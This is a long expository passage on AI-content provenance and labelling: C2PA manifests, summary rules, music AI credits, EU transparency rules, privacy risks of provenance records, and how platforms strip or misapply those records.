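A tool can also shorten a file's recorded history. C2PA requires it to copy the manifests of all ingredients it has validated unless a user or a setting directs it not to. The white paper describes "pruning, optimizing or summarizing a branch" of the history and replacing it with a source type on the ingredient. Suppose the generated street scene had arrived with six manifests that recorded the model, the prompt and a real photograph of the street used as a reference image. A tool could replace them all with the source type "Created using Generative AI", which is accurate but removes the link to the real photograph.

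After pruning, the ingredient has no pointer to a manifest, so the validator treats it like an ingredient that never had one and returns the same informational code. Redaction leaves a clearer trace. If someone removes an assertion from an earlier manifest, the new claim must declare the removal, and the entry for it must give a reason, such as that the assertion contained personal information or a trade secret. An investigator would much prefer a redacted record to a pruned one, but the standard permits both.

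So C2PA allows detailed records but doesn't guarantee them. C2PA says more than 500 members and 6,000 affiliates support the standard. Any of them could comply fully with manifests as sparse as the second one.

### How fine should the record be?

"Every part and every edit" could mean several things. The overhead figures in this table are my rough estimates and leave out the signature, which adds the same amount at every level of detail.

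| Grain | What the clip's record would contain | Size | Effort | Tool support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole file | One code for the clip | Under 100 bytes | A tick box, or automatic | Widest |
| Track or role | Picture: partly AI; voice: partly AI | A few hundred bytes | A short form at upload | Music credits; C2PA track ranges |
| Region | The three edits with times and areas | A few hundred bytes per edit | Automatic if the tool knows the boundaries | In the C2PA standard, but optional |
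| Prompt | The script of the voice and the prompt for the scene | Small for text, megabytes for reference images | Automatic inside one tool, hard across several | C2PA's "inputTo" ingredients |
| Keystroke | Every change to every sentence of the article | Many times the size of the text | Constant logging | No standard C2PA action |

Recording regions adds little to a file's size. A hundred edits at 500 bytes each add 50 kilobytes, far less than a minute of video takes up. Size becomes a serious objection when tools embed data. C2PA warns that embedded material stays in every later manifest that uses the file as an ingredient. If the generated scene arrived with ten reference images of 2 megabytes each, the clip would be 20 megabytes larger, and so would every compilation that used the clip. The standard lets tools store bulky assertions on a server instead. But validators don't fetch them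 during ordinary validation or treat a dead link as a failure, so this data could disappear without anyone noticing.

Recording every edit stops making sense at the level of keystrokes. An article of 500 words has about 3,000 characters. If logging each keystroke with its time and position took 100 bytes, the log would be 300 kilobytes, a hundred times the size of the article, even without corrections. C2PA instead has a field for marking that a tool repeated the same action, so many identical brush strokes can share one entry.

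The harder problem is getting different programs to work together. One editing suite can list the regions of all three edits because they are all in its own timeline. If the editor removed the sign in a separate program that exports an ordinary video file, the suite can record only that someone imported a file, and the entry for the sign depends on the other program having written a manifest. This is a reason to record regions rather than prompts by default, since each program is more likely to have data on which seconds it changed than to have the full recipe.

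The clip's record also needs at least region-level detail to identify the quotation. A track-level record would show only that some of the speech is synthetic, so if a bystander speaks in the phone footage too, a viewer couldn't tell which of the two voices is synthetic.

### Credits by role in music

The music industry has begun using AI disclosures that are more detailed than a single label for each song but don't log every edit. In September 2025 Spotify announced support for a standard for AI disclosures in music credits, developed through DDEX, the industry's metadata standards body. The credits record where AI played a part, such as vocals, instrumentation or post-production. Spotify's *FIGHTING IMPERSONATION, SPAM, AND DECEPTION* calls AI use "increasingly a spectrum, not a binary" and argues that nobody should have to sort every song into "is AI" or "not AI".

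We Rave You's *spotify is now showing ai credits in song info* (2026) dates the beta launch to 16 April 2026 and explains that an artist or label declares the AI use when uploading a track through a distributor. The declaration reaches Spotify in the DDEX data that already carries other song information, and listeners see it beside the names of the songwriter and producer. The industry only had to add a field to its existing pipeline, which is a large advantage over C2PA.

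Use is still limited. DistroKid was the first distributor to support the system. Music Business Worldwide's *Spotify to show AI tags in Song Credits* reports that the credits appeared only in the mobile app, and only where artists had chosen to disclose AI use. Spotify added a note that the credits show how AI contributed and don't mean the entire track is AI-generated. Apple Music has its own tags. Sound Credit, a credit-software company in Memphis, has announced a tool that links each AI contribution to a role, such as guitar or mixing, and to the program that performed it.

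Within four months of the launch, Spotify also added coarser labels. Carman (2026), in *Spotify asks artists to disclose whether they’re humans or AI*, reported in August that users could flag AI-generated songs and keep them out of their recommendations. Two days later, Gomez Sarmiento (2026), in *Spotify will now label AI creators posing as human artists*, described an "AI Persona" badge for artist profiles, due from mid-September. This suggests to me that credits by role don't answer everything listeners want to know. A credit for AI vocals helps someone curious about how a song was made, but it doesn't reveal whether the artist exists.

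The credits also miss people who would rather not declare anything. *Leaked Label Report Exposes Unlabeled AI Music on Streamers* (Houghton, 2026) covers a leaked report in which a major record label found AI-generated tracks with millions of plays and no AI label on Spotify, Apple Music and YouTube. The record label has an obvious interest in this result, but the finding fits what one would expect of a voluntary scheme. A coarse label that depended on the same declarations would have the same gap.

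Another weakness, according to the law firm Venable (2026), is that a term like "AI-assisted" has to keep its meaning as it moves between tools and companies. If each service invents its own labels, the meaning of a detailed declaration made at upload can change along the way. Music has a head start because record labels and distributors already exchange data in one format. A news clip passes through phones, editing programs and social networks that share no such format for credits, and C2PA's examples show that even one organisation can struggle to use its codes consistently.

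## The case for a full record with a short summary on top

Even in simplified form, the clip's manifest is about thirty lines long, and few people scrolling through a feed will read it. A compromise is to keep the whole record and show the public a one-line summary. A curious viewer can open a panel for more, and an investigator can read every entry.

The compromise also lets readers check the label. If a site put "AI modified" on a wholly synthetic video, anyone who opened the record could show that the label was wrong. Without a record, readers have to take the label on trust.

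The hard part is condensing a thirty-line record into a one-line summary. This requires a rule for which entries count, and the people who design these systems seldom write that rule down.

### C2PA's four levels

C2PA publishes advice for designers of apps that display Content Credentials. It strongly recommends four levels of detail, which for the clip would look roughly like this:

- Level 1 is a small icon. It shows that a record exists and warns the viewer if the record has failed its checks.
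- Level 2 is a short summary of who signed the record, when they signed it, how the file began and, where relevant, whether AI was a source.
- Level 3 lists the three AI edits, along with the phone footage and the generated scene as ingredients.
- Level 4 exposes everything down to the hashes and signatures, usually in a separate tool for journalists, lawyers and forensic experts.

The default icon at level 1 is a pin-shaped badge that would look the same on the clip as on untouched phone footage, so it doesn't work as an AI label. Apps can add an AI notice at this level, and C2PA expects that some laws will require one. The icon is also a weak summary on its own. According to C2PA's *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026), most of the public won't know the standard yet, so websites should explain the icon in plain language nearby.

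C2PA is also wary of short AI labels. It notes that "Made with AI" could mean a model made all of the work or only part of it. It discourages labels like "AI-edited" unless the app can add verifiable context about how AI affected the content. It also tells designers not to judge whether AI changed the meaning. The EU's "AI modified" icon, shown alone, is close to what C2PA advises against.

C2PA's alternative is to show viewers where the change happened and let them decide. A video player could colour the altered parts of the timeline, for example. For the clip, this would be accurate but slightly misleading, because the longest coloured part would mark the ten seconds with the missing sign and the shortest would mark the synthetic quotation.

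### The EU's version

The EU's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* layers information in two places. One is the detection tools that providers must offer so that people can check whether a given AI system made or changed a file. The tool has to show whether its result comes from metadata, a watermark or something else. It may also show how much of the content AI generated or changed, and where the changes are. The code encourages providers to tier access to these details to avoid overwhelming the public with potentially confusing information.

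That proportion covers only what the provider's own system did. If the voice, the sign removal and the street scene came from three companies, a viewer could consult three tools and get three partial answers, and nobody has a duty to combine them.

The other place is the visible label, where publishers can already put details in a second layer behind the icon. A voluntary task force will look into an interactive version that draws on provenance data and shows what AI changed. It will also work towards common ways of describing the type of AI involvement, but the code sets no deadline for either.

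The EU icon shows whether AI was involved, while C2PA's pin shows whether there is a record to open. A site could sensibly show both, with the letters "AI" in the corner of the picture and the pin in the player's frame, since C2PA advises against building the pin into the picture, where anyone could fake it.

### How many people open the details?

The best available figures suggest that hardly anyone interacts with AI labels. Meta's *Labeling AI Content* (2025) gives counts of views and actions for its "AI info" label over 29 days in October 2024. A "view" means the label appeared on someone's screen, and an "action" means someone did something with it, such as clicking to learn more. The last two columns of the table come from dividing Meta's rounded totals.

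| Platform | Label views | Actions | Views per action | Labelled items with at least one action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 380 billion | 26 million | about 15,000 | 1.7% |
| Instagram | 1 trillion | 60 million | about 17,000 | 4% |
| Threads | 150 million | 480,000 | about 300 | 10% |

These figures overstate the public's indifference. One person can see hundreds of labels in a day, many without noticing, so the share of people who have ever opened one must be far higher than one in 15,000. A generic label may also be less rewarding to click than one that leads to a list of edits. But even if a better panel attracted a hundred times as many clicks, more than 99% of label views on Facebook and Instagram would still not lead to a click.

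Newer figures on panels that show Content Credentials are scarcer and no more encouraging. According to the tracking site ExtScope's *Adobe Content Authenticity*, Adobe's browser extension for inspecting credentials had about 6,000 users in June 2026. The source is weak, but the number would have to be too low by a factor of a thousand to be encouraging. Most images also have no credentials to inspect. IPTC's *C2PA content credentials*, a running count from its own image crawler, had found a manifest in 15 of 6,845 images (0.22%) by July 2026.

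Supporters of layers can reply that the details don't need a mass audience. Meta's last column supports this, since for one Facebook item in sixty, at least one person acted on the label. A single fact-checker who opens the clip's record and finds the synthetic voice can publish a correction. That is a good reason to keep the record, but the correction only helps viewers who come across it. Everyone else sees only the top line, so the rule that produces it matters a great deal.

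### One clip, several summary rules

A summary rule takes the detailed record as its input and returns the short label. Here are six results for the clip, assuming that it has the full manifest with times, areas and tracks:

| Rule | Label on the clip | Can software apply it from the manifest alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Any AI at all | "Contains AI" | Yes, if no part of the history is missing |
| More than 20% AI, by running time (35%) or picture time (30%) | "Contains AI" | Only if the tools recorded times |
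| More than 20% AI, by picture area (14.2%) or sound (5%) | No label | Only if the tools recorded times, areas and tracks |
| The most altered part | "Includes an AI-generated scene" | Yes, if the source types are right |
| The part that carries the factual claim | "AI voice speaks the quotation" | No |
| The latest manifest only | No label, once someone has re-encoded the clip | Yes |

**Any AI at all.** Software can check whether a work used any AI by searching every action and ingredient for the three AI codes. If it finds none, it can report "no AI" only if every file in the history has a manifest marked as listing all actions. Otherwise it should report "unknown", because a file without a manifest, such as an old phone video, has no AI codes either. Even a history that looks complete may already have been summarized, because a tool that prunes a branch has to choose one code for everything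 that happened in it.

With a threshold share of 20%, whether a work gets a label depends entirely on what the software counts, and each of the four percentages is a defensible choice. The wording of the threshold also matters. A language model wrote exactly two of the article's ten sentences, so the article would get a label under "at least 20%" but not under "more than 20%".

Software also can't always compute a share, because C2PA makes the regions optional. The sparse manifest lists one AI edit with no time or area, so software could assume the edit covers the whole clip and report 100% AI, or ignore the edit and report 0%. Ordinary trimming also changes the share. A repost of the first 20 seconds would include the entire synthetic quotation, but AI would account for only 15% of the running time, so the label would disappear.

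Labeling a work by its **most altered part** avoids dilution, since adding real footage to the clip doesn't make the generated scene any less generated. Software could rank "Created using Generative AI" above "Edited using Generative AI" and describe whichever part ranks highest. In the clip, the voice and the scene rank equally. If the software breaks the tie by choosing the longer part, the label warns viewers about eight seconds of possibly harmless illustration and omits the voice.

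The software could name both, and "AI-generated voice and street scene" is probably the best label any automatic rule could give this clip. That label works because there are only two items to name. A documentary with forty generated inserts would need another rule to choose among them, and C2PA already advises apps not to list a video's ingredients unless they are few and easy to interpret. The ranking also depends on developers assigning source types consistently, and a developer who copied C2PA's own examples could make a denoised shot rank as the most altered part of a film.

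Summarizing the part that carries the factual claim would help viewers most, but software can't identify that part from the manifest. The record has the time span and track of the voice, but no standard field for how much the story depends on it. The example manifest includes the words "synthetic voice speaks the quotation" only because the editor typed them into an optional description.

A language model with the transcript and the article could probably pick out the quotation, but it would be making an editorial judgement from the story. It would struggle with the sign, whose words appear only in the original footage.

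C2PA's advice against judging meaning makes sense for a social network, which knows nothing about how the editor made the clip. It's less convincing for the news site, which chose the quotation and put it at the centre of the story.

C2PA reports that previous apps have summarised only the active manifest, which is the latest one, and it urges designers to consider the whole history. If a site re-encodes a finished clip for the web, the newest manifest records only that step, so an app that reads only that manifest would display no AI notice. Adobe's *Generative AI content transparency* explains that when someone combines files, the new file gets its own record with the details of each source inside it, so the same problem can occur.

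### Software proposes, an editor decides

A news site could have software apply the "any AI" rule to decide whether the clip needs a label, and have an editor choose which alteration the label describes. If the editor did nothing, the label would default to "Contains AI" or, when there were only a few edits, a list of them.

*Drupal and C2PA* (Pagano, 2026) describes something close to this for images, using three add-ons for Drupal, a system for running websites. The first reads the C2PA signature of an uploaded image and proposes an AI grade, which the editor confirms or changes. The second shows a label where the law requires one. The third signs the published copies again, with the site's declaration inside, because even resizing an image breaks the original signature.

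Pagano created the labelling add-on and tried the chain on a test site, so this is evidence that the software works, but it doesn't show whether newsrooms will use it. The grade applies to the whole image, so a version for the clip would also have to ask the editor which of the three alterations matters most.

The site could store the answer in the manifest, since C2PA lets anyone define custom assertions. But other apps may well not display it, because C2PA advises caution in showing custom assertions from earlier signers. A standard field for "the publisher considers this the main alteration" would fix that. An unscrupulous publisher would name the street scene there, but anyone who checked the full record would still find the voice.

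### Platforms write their own rules

Most people will see the clip on a social network, which decides on the summary. C2PA sets requirements for tools that write and read the records, and deliberately leaves their implementation open. Some developers of checking tools also leave the summary to others. OpenAI's *Content provenance* explains that the company's image-checking service returns separate results for Content Credentials and for SynthID, a watermark from Google DeepMind, with no overall verdict. This is defensible because the two signals can disagree, but every developer who uses the service then has to invent a rule for summarizing them.

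Meta still labels posts that AI created, but for posts that AI only modified, it puts the information in the menu. The clip's manifest contains both codes, and Meta's explanation doesn't cover that case. Meta separately requires uploaders to declare realistic AI audio and video, and one of its examples is a reel with a realistic AI voiceover. So the news site would have to declare the clip whatever the manifest contained, and the detailed record might not affect the label.

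TikTok uses C2PA records to find AI content, and Fortune (2024) reported that it was the first social media company to agree to do so. YouTube has used them for the opposite purpose, to identify camera footage. PetaPixel's *YouTube's New Content Credentials Point Toward a More Transparent Future* (2024) covered the launch of its "Captured with a camera" label, which requires C2PA support at every step and no edits that break the chain or obscure the source. The clip presumably wouldn't qualify, but neither would most genuine phone footage, so a viewer can't conclude anything from a missing label.

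Platforms also disagree about fully AI-generated files, which should be easy to label because there is no mixture to summarise. For *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*, Indicator, a publication that covers digital deception, posted more than 200 images and videos made with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67% of the files it posted there, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images.

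IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress* attributes much of the difference in this March 2026 audit to which fields each platform reads. Instagram seems to read IPTC's plain metadata and ignore C2PA, while LinkedIn does the reverse. Pinterest reads both, but it handled OpenAI's simple C2PA records and missed Google's more complex ones. That is a bad sign for composite works, whose records are even more complex. IPTC wants AI companies to write the information in both places, which would help when a single code describes the whole file. But IPTC's plain metadata can't carry the clip's three edits with their times, so a platform that reads only that metadata can't find the voice.

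Europe's task force could at least agree on a common rule for publishers who have signed the code. Social networks that only host the clip have no labelling duty under Article 50, so they could keep using their own rules.

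## The case for naming who is responsible and labelling only what misleads

Software can summarise the clip's record in half a dozen ways, nearly all of which start from where someone used AI. Some critics think this is the wrong thing to disclose, because knowing how much AI went into a work does little to help people judge whether to believe it. The clip's most important alteration lasts only three seconds, and a site can mislead viewers without any AI by posting two-year-old protest footage under today's date. These critics want publishers to take responsibility for what they publish and to warn viewers only about the parts that could mislead them.

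### Process labels and impact labels

In *Labeling AI-Generated Content* (2024), Wittenberg, Epstein, Berinsky and Rand distinguish two aims that a label can have. A process label describes how someone made or edited the content. An impact label warns that the content may mislead, whatever tools its maker used. Some cases call for one label and not the other:

| Case | Process label (AI use)? | Impact label? |
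|---|---|---|
| A synthetic voice speaks the key quotation | Yes | Yes |
| AI paints out a shampoo advertisement | Yes | No |
| AI paints out a street name | Yes | Probably |
| An editor cuts the word "not" from a real quotation by hand | No | Yes |
| A site puts today's date on old footage | No | Yes |

The EU's deep-fake rule mixes the two aims. A publisher needs a label only if the content would falsely appear authentic or truthful, which is a test of impact, but the label it must show is "AI", which describes process. In one European Commission example, a science presenter can walk through mountains in front of an AI animation of retreating glaciers without a deep-fake label, because the animation is plainly an illustration. The Commission also gives an example of a deep fake, an AI-manipulated picture of two real footballers outside a building that resembles a stadium.

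The last two rows of the table fall outside this rule because nobody used AI. The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, comes closer to a true impact label. It lists prominent markings on pictures, sound and video that falsely appear authentic among the measures very large platforms may take against systemic risks. The Commission notes that this applies regardless of the technology used. But marking is only one option for the platforms, and the provision doesn't bind the news site.

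Impact labels are harder to apply because they depend on someone's judgement. Under the guidelines, the publisher should consider the audience it can reasonably foresee, including children and older people, but not everyone who might see the content once it is shared. So a video that the site's subscribers would recognise as a reconstruction could go unlabelled and then mislead strangers on a social network. The person making the judgement also works for the publisher, which often prefers not to label.

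Supporters reply that labelling by process has its own drawback. While experts were drafting the EU code, CCIA Europe, a technology lobby group, warned that labels on everything from spell-checked emails to filtered photos would "lose all meaning". The final rules exempt spell-checking and light corrections, which weakens the warning, but it still applies to a label that treats the shampoo advertisement and the quotation alike.

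### An editor who answers for the text

One practical version of this position makes a named person or publisher responsible for the whole work. EU law already allows this for text by exempting AI text that someone has reviewed and taken editorial responsibility for.

For the review to count, the European Commission requires someone with relevant knowledge to examine the substance of the text and, at a minimum, check the facts. Correcting the spelling, having an editorial policy or approving the text at a glance isn't enough. A site also falls short if a second AI system edits its articles and a human editor only skims them for grammar.

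The publisher should also make it easy to find out who holds editorial responsibility and how to contact them. It can name a company or a job title instead of a person. The Commission allows these details to appear in a website's terms and conditions, but it rejects that location for an AI label because people seldom read the terms. An article could therefore comply with the law with neither a label nor a name next to it.

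The model wrote or rephrased five of the ten sentences in the article under the clip. If an editor checks those sentences against the reporter's notes and approves the article, the site is exempt from labelling it. If someone then asks a model to rewrite a paragraph, the exemption lapses, because the Commission treats any substantive AI change after approval as unreviewed. To prove that a rewrite came before the approval, the site would need a record of when each happened.

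The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* doesn't require signatories to keep such a log. Media companies that already follow editorial standards can rely on their existing procedures. Other signatories must adopt a policy that gives the name, role and contact details of the responsible person or company and describes the staff and measures that ensure review. They don't have to document the review of individual texts, and they can choose whether to record what the AI did. An inspector could therefore confirm that a site has an editor and a policy but might not be able to confirm that anyone read a particular article.

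The code adds that the commitment must not affect media freedom or the protection of sources, which is a good reason not to let officials inspect newsroom logs. But without inspections, the exemption depends on trust. WITNESS (2026), a human rights group that took part in drafting the code, warned that the exemption for reviewed text should not become a loophole.

Even so, readers can complain to a responsible editor and demand a correction, and in some cases they can sue the publisher. An "AI modified" label doesn't identify anyone they can contact.

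### Certifying genuine recordings

Another version of the position is to sign genuine recordings and leave everything else unmarked. News organisations want to prove that their footage is real, whereas people who make convincing fakes have no reason to label them. Signing would also help counter people who are caught on real video and claim it's a deepfake. Masnick (2026), in *The EU Wanted A Deepfake Detector. It Got An AI Scarlet Letter*, argues that such claims, though usually unsuccessful, are the biggest effect of deepfakes so far.

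Broadcasters have started to move this way. The Japanese article *ウクライナで拡散するAI偽情報 「本物の映像」をどう証明するか、AIと戦争が変えた「C2PA」の意義* (Kodera, 2026) covers a conference on media provenance held in Tokyo on 13 October. Kodera writes that people once hoped C2PA signatures would help expose fakes, but the question is now how to sign what is real. The article links this change to the war in Ukraine, where the public broadcaster has had to deal with disinformation.

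Camera makers are further along than broadcasters. Sony released the first camcorder to support C2PA, the PXW-Z300, in 2025 and has since extended video signing to some of its mirrorless and cinema cameras. Sony and Reuters have demonstrated a system that delivers live footage to editors almost immediately. More of the still photographs that reach Japanese broadcasters now have C2PA data.

The broadcaster's own equipment then has to preserve the signature. Adobe Premiere supports C2PA, but the specialist editing programs that newsrooms use don't, according to Kodera. Servers, encoders and archives would need to support it too, and Japanese broadcasters can't yet send the data over the air to televisions. Kodera's tasks for broadcasters include requiring C2PA support in new equipment and signing with the organisation's identity.

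Phones matter more for a clip like the one in the example. Google has signed photographs from its Pixel 10 phones since 2025. Apple seems less far along, though the evidence is thin. gen-ai.news' *Apple, Content Authenticity, and the War to Prove What's Real* (2026), a summary of a PetaPixel article from 12 October, lists Apple among the companies engaging with content authenticity but describes signing in the iPhone camera as something Apple might do. Until Apple does so, many genuine recordings will have no signature.

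Certification also works badly for composite works. The phone's signature covers the original footage, so it can't certify the edited clip. The site could publish the signed original next to the clip. Anyone could then read the missing sign and hear that nobody in the footage spoke the quotation. That would be good practice whatever label the site chose, as long as the original doesn't put anyone in danger.

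### Harm to the people in the records

A detailed record describes people as well as files, and some of those people have good reasons to stay anonymous. WITNESS's July 2026 report *C2PA Content Credentials and the Surveillance Risk* uses seven scenarios to explore how provenance records could expose people.

Masnick (2026), in *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI*, retells the story of a documentary maker whose editing software supports C2PA, which her distributors require. When she installed the software, she entered her name, email address and country. By default, it attaches her account details to every file she exports, and the option to stop this is in an advanced settings panel that she has never opened. She films a confrontation between managers and workers who are organising without official recognition, and tries to send the clip anonymously to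 a press freedom group abroad. The file contains her name, even though she hasn't used AI at any point.

Other dangers in the report involve deliberate misuse. A government could require journalists to register their identity before their work can carry verified credentials, and C2PA's specification would already allow it. People who check content are also at risk, because a verification service can record what they looked at. *When AI transparency tools might endanger human rights*, a summary of the report by the law firm Marks & Clerk, describes a government tracing a critic through credentials, and someone losing a role because they verified content the government disliked.

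These scenarios are invented, so they show how exposure could happen but not how often it does. The documentary maker's scenario is the most convincing because it requires only an ordinary default setting and a busy person.

WITNESS still sees value in detailed records. It wants the EU to make privacy-preserving provenance compulsory, and its main complaint about the code is that the code requires little more than a flag for AI. It also argues that "the right to remain unverified" matters as much as the ability to verify. That right is a problem for people who want to certify genuine recordings. If audiences learn to trust only signed footage, a witness who leaves out her details for safety will lose credibility.

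Simple AI marks can also hurt people who use AI legitimately. Masnick complains that a mark with only two values, AI or no AI, puts non-native English speakers and some disabled people who use AI for legitimate help in the same category as people who use it to deceive. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) notes that Anthropic's text watermark could end up in press releases that people wrote themselves and only asked the model to clean up or translate. Monash Lens' *It's not cheating, it's quiet efficiency* points out that the mark can't show how the author used AI or whether anyone should condemn that use.

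The EU's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* offers some protection by letting companies restrict the detector to verified experts, because text watermarks can give misleading results. However, those experts include educational organisations, and a university is more likely than a stranger online to accuse a student who writes in a second language.

### What redaction can hide

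Defenders of detailed records reply that nobody has to include a name. C2PA's *Due Diligence Actions* states that its workflows require no sensitive information, and it offers anonymous or pseudonymous signing and redaction. To redact a file, someone adds an update manifest, a new signed record that changes the metadata but not the picture or sound.

The EU rules take a similar approach. The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* encourages providers to keep privacy-sensitive information out of the richer metadata it recommends, and to put any that a user asks to include in a separate field. According to PPC Land's *EU AI content rules force publishers to label* (2026), the Commission's guidelines treat marking as concerning how content was made, not who made it, so companies shouldn't process creators' details for marking. The code's signatories must also delete content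 uploaded to their detection tools immediately after checking it, but may keep traffic logs for a limited time to prevent abuse.

None of this would have helped the documentary maker. The code covers companies that provide generative AI, and she used an ordinary editing program. Redaction requires her to know there's something to remove, and it doesn't affect copies she has already sent. A default that left the identity field empty until she chose to fill it in would have protected her.

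How useful a redacted record is depends on what someone wants to learn from it. For the clip's three AI edits, the useful details are the times, the areas of the frame and the tools, which seldom identify anyone. C2PA's technical specification prohibits redacting the list of actions, so an investigator could still find the synthetic voice at second 12 after the news site removed the phone owner's name and location. But a name typed into the description of an edit would have to stay too.

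The conflict is much sharper for genuine recordings. The place, time and device connect the phone footage to that street on that day, but they could also lead the police to the person who held the phone. Redacting them makes the record safer, but it then supports little more than the claim that somebody signed a video.

*Privacy for C2PA signers* (Paquin, 2026) describes a compromise for this problem. A photographer who documents human rights abuses signs as a member of a news agency without revealing which member. The agency doesn't want to be able to identify the photographer, because a court or government could then force it to do so. Viewers lose the details and rely on the agency's reputation, so here too an organisation answers for the content.

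Redacting one file at a time also doesn't prevent profiling. The WITNESS report, in the passages on Techdirt, gives the example of a state that collects months of records and uses their times and places to map an activist photographer's movements, even though no single record looks sensitive. To prevent this, she would have to leave the time and place out of everything she published, including the pictures for which they would be the best evidence.

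### An editor's name on the clip

Suppose the site adds "Editor responsible: Ana Kovač" to the clip, with a contact address and no AI label. The name is invented.

This works well for the painted-out sign. Whether its removal matters is an editorial question, and Kovač can answer it because she knows what the sign said and why she removed it. If a viewer suspects she was hiding the location, she can release the original shot or publish a correction. If the sign was an advertisement, most viewers lose nothing in the meantime. If it was a street name, a note such as "street sign removed to protect a resident" would serve them better than "AI modified", and would be just as useful if she had painted the sign out by hand.

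She can only do this if the newsroom has kept the original and a list of edits. The position therefore still requires a detailed record, at least a private one, and that record can put a source at risk if someone obtains it.

Naming an editor helps much less with the synthetic quotation. Viewers who hear a voice in a news clip assume it is a recording of someone speaking, and an editor's name on the screen doesn't correct them. If Kovač has checked that the words match a minister's written statement, she can vouch for the words but not for the apparent recording. The exemption for reviewed material in EU law likewise covers text but not sound or video.

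The other half of the position, labelling what misleads, does cover the voice. But Kovač has to decide that the voice could mislead, and a site that invented the quotation on purpose could just as easily give a false name or no name at all.

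## Does the record survive editing and posting?

A news site can attach a complete manifest to its clip, but most viewers will see a copy that a social network, a messaging app or another editor has processed. The manifest is useful to them only if it survives that processing, and so far it usually hasn't.

### How ordinary handling breaks the record

Ordinary editing and posting can destroy a manifest even if nobody attacks it. Social networks re-encode the videos they receive, and changing a single bit is enough to break the hard binding, as *On the Difficulty of Constructing a Robust and Publicly-Detectable Watermark* (2025) points out. According to *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026), this happens even when the picture looks identical. A screenshot or screen recording is a new file that never had the manifest. *Dream machine* (2026) notes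 that the chain of provenance also breaks when a file passes through a tool that doesn't support the standard.

The result from a validator depends on what happened to the clip:

| What happened | What the validator finds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A supporting tool re-encoded the clip and signed a new manifest | The old manifests and the new one | Valid, with a full history |
| A tool re-encoded the clip and copied the old manifest across | A manifest whose hard binding doesn't match | Failure |
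| A platform removed the manifest, or someone recorded the screen | No manifest | Nothing to check |
| A tool without C2PA support exported the clip, and a supporting tool then opened it | A new manifest with an ingredient of unknown origin | Valid, with a gap in the history |

The failure in the second row is the same one a validator reports when someone has replaced a frame. An app that follows C2PA's advice and warns about failed records would therefore warn viewers about harmless compression. A platform that compresses every upload has a reason to drop the manifest, since a missing record produces no warning. To keep a record without triggering warnings, it would have to sign a new manifest for every file it processes.

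Golaszewski and colleagues find two security claims in the C2PA specifications. The claims cover tampered credentials and changed bits, but neither helps with a file that has lost its entire record.

A viewer can't conclude much from a missing record either. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) argues that people will be deterred from removing records only if a missing record counts as suspicious, and that treating it as suspicious makes sense only if genuine material carries records too. Most genuine material currently doesn't. IPTC's crawler found manifests in 0.22% of images, so distrusting files without one would mean distrusting nearly all images.

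### What the tests found

The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025) describes an October test in which reporters generated a video with OpenAI's Sora, confirmed that it had Content Credentials and posted it to eight large platforms with the default settings. None of the platforms kept the credentials or let users see them. Only YouTube disclosed anything. Its label, "Altered or synthetic content", did not mention AI and appeared in a description that viewers had to click to open.

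One file can't establish how often a platform strips records, but the record was lost in all eight tests, which suggests that platforms then normally stripped records from AI video. The newspaper also found that the version of Sora for software developers added neither credentials nor a visible watermark, so a video without a record may never have had one.

Indicator's audits tested platforms' labels, not the provenance records behind them. In October 2025, Indicator published 516 posts with AI images and videos on five platforms, which correctly labelled 169 (33%). By the second audit, in March 2026, every platform except Instagram had improved.

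The best recent evidence on the records themselves comes from *Drowning in AI Slop* (Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues, 2026). On 21 September, the researchers used ten AI tools to generate 17 photorealistic images and videos of a person walking down a street. Fifteen of the files had machine-readable signs of AI. The researchers posted them from an empty account, checked after 24 hours which had an automatic label, and downloaded the posted copies to see which signs remained.

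| Platform | Uploads labelled | What the platform added to downloaded copies |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 14 of 17 | No C2PA signal |
| TikTok | 10 of 17 | Its own AI label, in ordinary metadata and C2PA |
| X | 7 of 17 | No C2PA signal |
| YouTube | 5 of 8 | C2PA signals in some files |

The downloads had lost most of the original signals, except those that OpenAI's and Google's checking tools could read, which include SynthID. Only three of the ten tools (Gemini, OpenAI's tool and Runway) had embedded SynthID. With most of the other seven, a person who downloaded a file and reposted it would pass on little or no machine-readable evidence that AI was used.

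The labelling results are better than the survival results because a platform can read a manifest on arrival, use it to choose a label and then discard it. This process would reduce the 60-second clip's record of three edits, with their times and areas, to one label. TikTok improves on this by writing its label into the file, but that label still doesn't include the details in the original manifest.

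Platforms don't always label a file, even when its provenance record is intact. TikTok labelled neither the OpenAI image nor the OpenAI video, though both had C2PA data and a watermark.

The study used one account on one day and covered only some kinds of post from Instagram and X, because the others couldn't be downloaded. It also couldn't show what the platforms kept on their own servers, so a platform might still hold the whole manifest and give it to a court. All the test files were wholly AI-generated. None of these audits posted a composite work to test whether its regions survived, although a platform that discards the manifest also discards the regions recorded in it.

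### Records that survive and point to the wrong place

Even a manifest that survives can mislead, because later trims and crops shift the parts it describes.

Trimming the first ten seconds of the clip moves the generated street scene from seconds 40–48 to seconds 30–38. A player that still used the old times would flag eight seconds of genuine phone footage and leave the generated scene unmarked.

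Cropping does the same to areas. Storing them as percentages protects them only against resizing. The example manifest placed the painted-out sign between 60% and 80% of the frame's width. If an editor removes the left quarter of the frame, each edge's new position is its old position minus 25, divided by 0.75. The sign now lies between 46.7% and 73.3%, and a box drawn from the old figures covers only half of it. The error is larger for areas closer to the cropped side. A sign between 40% and 60% would move to between 20% and 46.7%, and the old box would cover only a quarter of it.

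Software can easily correct for one recorded edit, but a combination of edits may be ambiguous. Suppose a tool trims ten seconds from the clip and speeds it up by a quarter. If it trims first, the generated scene runs from second 24 to second 30.4. If it speeds the clip up first, the scene runs from second 22 to second 28.4. A manifest needn't record the order of edits, so it can list both edits correctly without showing which timing is right.

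A flag for the whole file has no times that editing could make wrong, which is an advantage of coarse records. But the flag can remain after the material it described has been cut. The first ten seconds of the clip contain no AI, so a "contains AI" flag would be false on an excerpt of just those seconds. Given the original times of the three AI edits and a record of the cut, software could work out that none of them remain in the excerpt.

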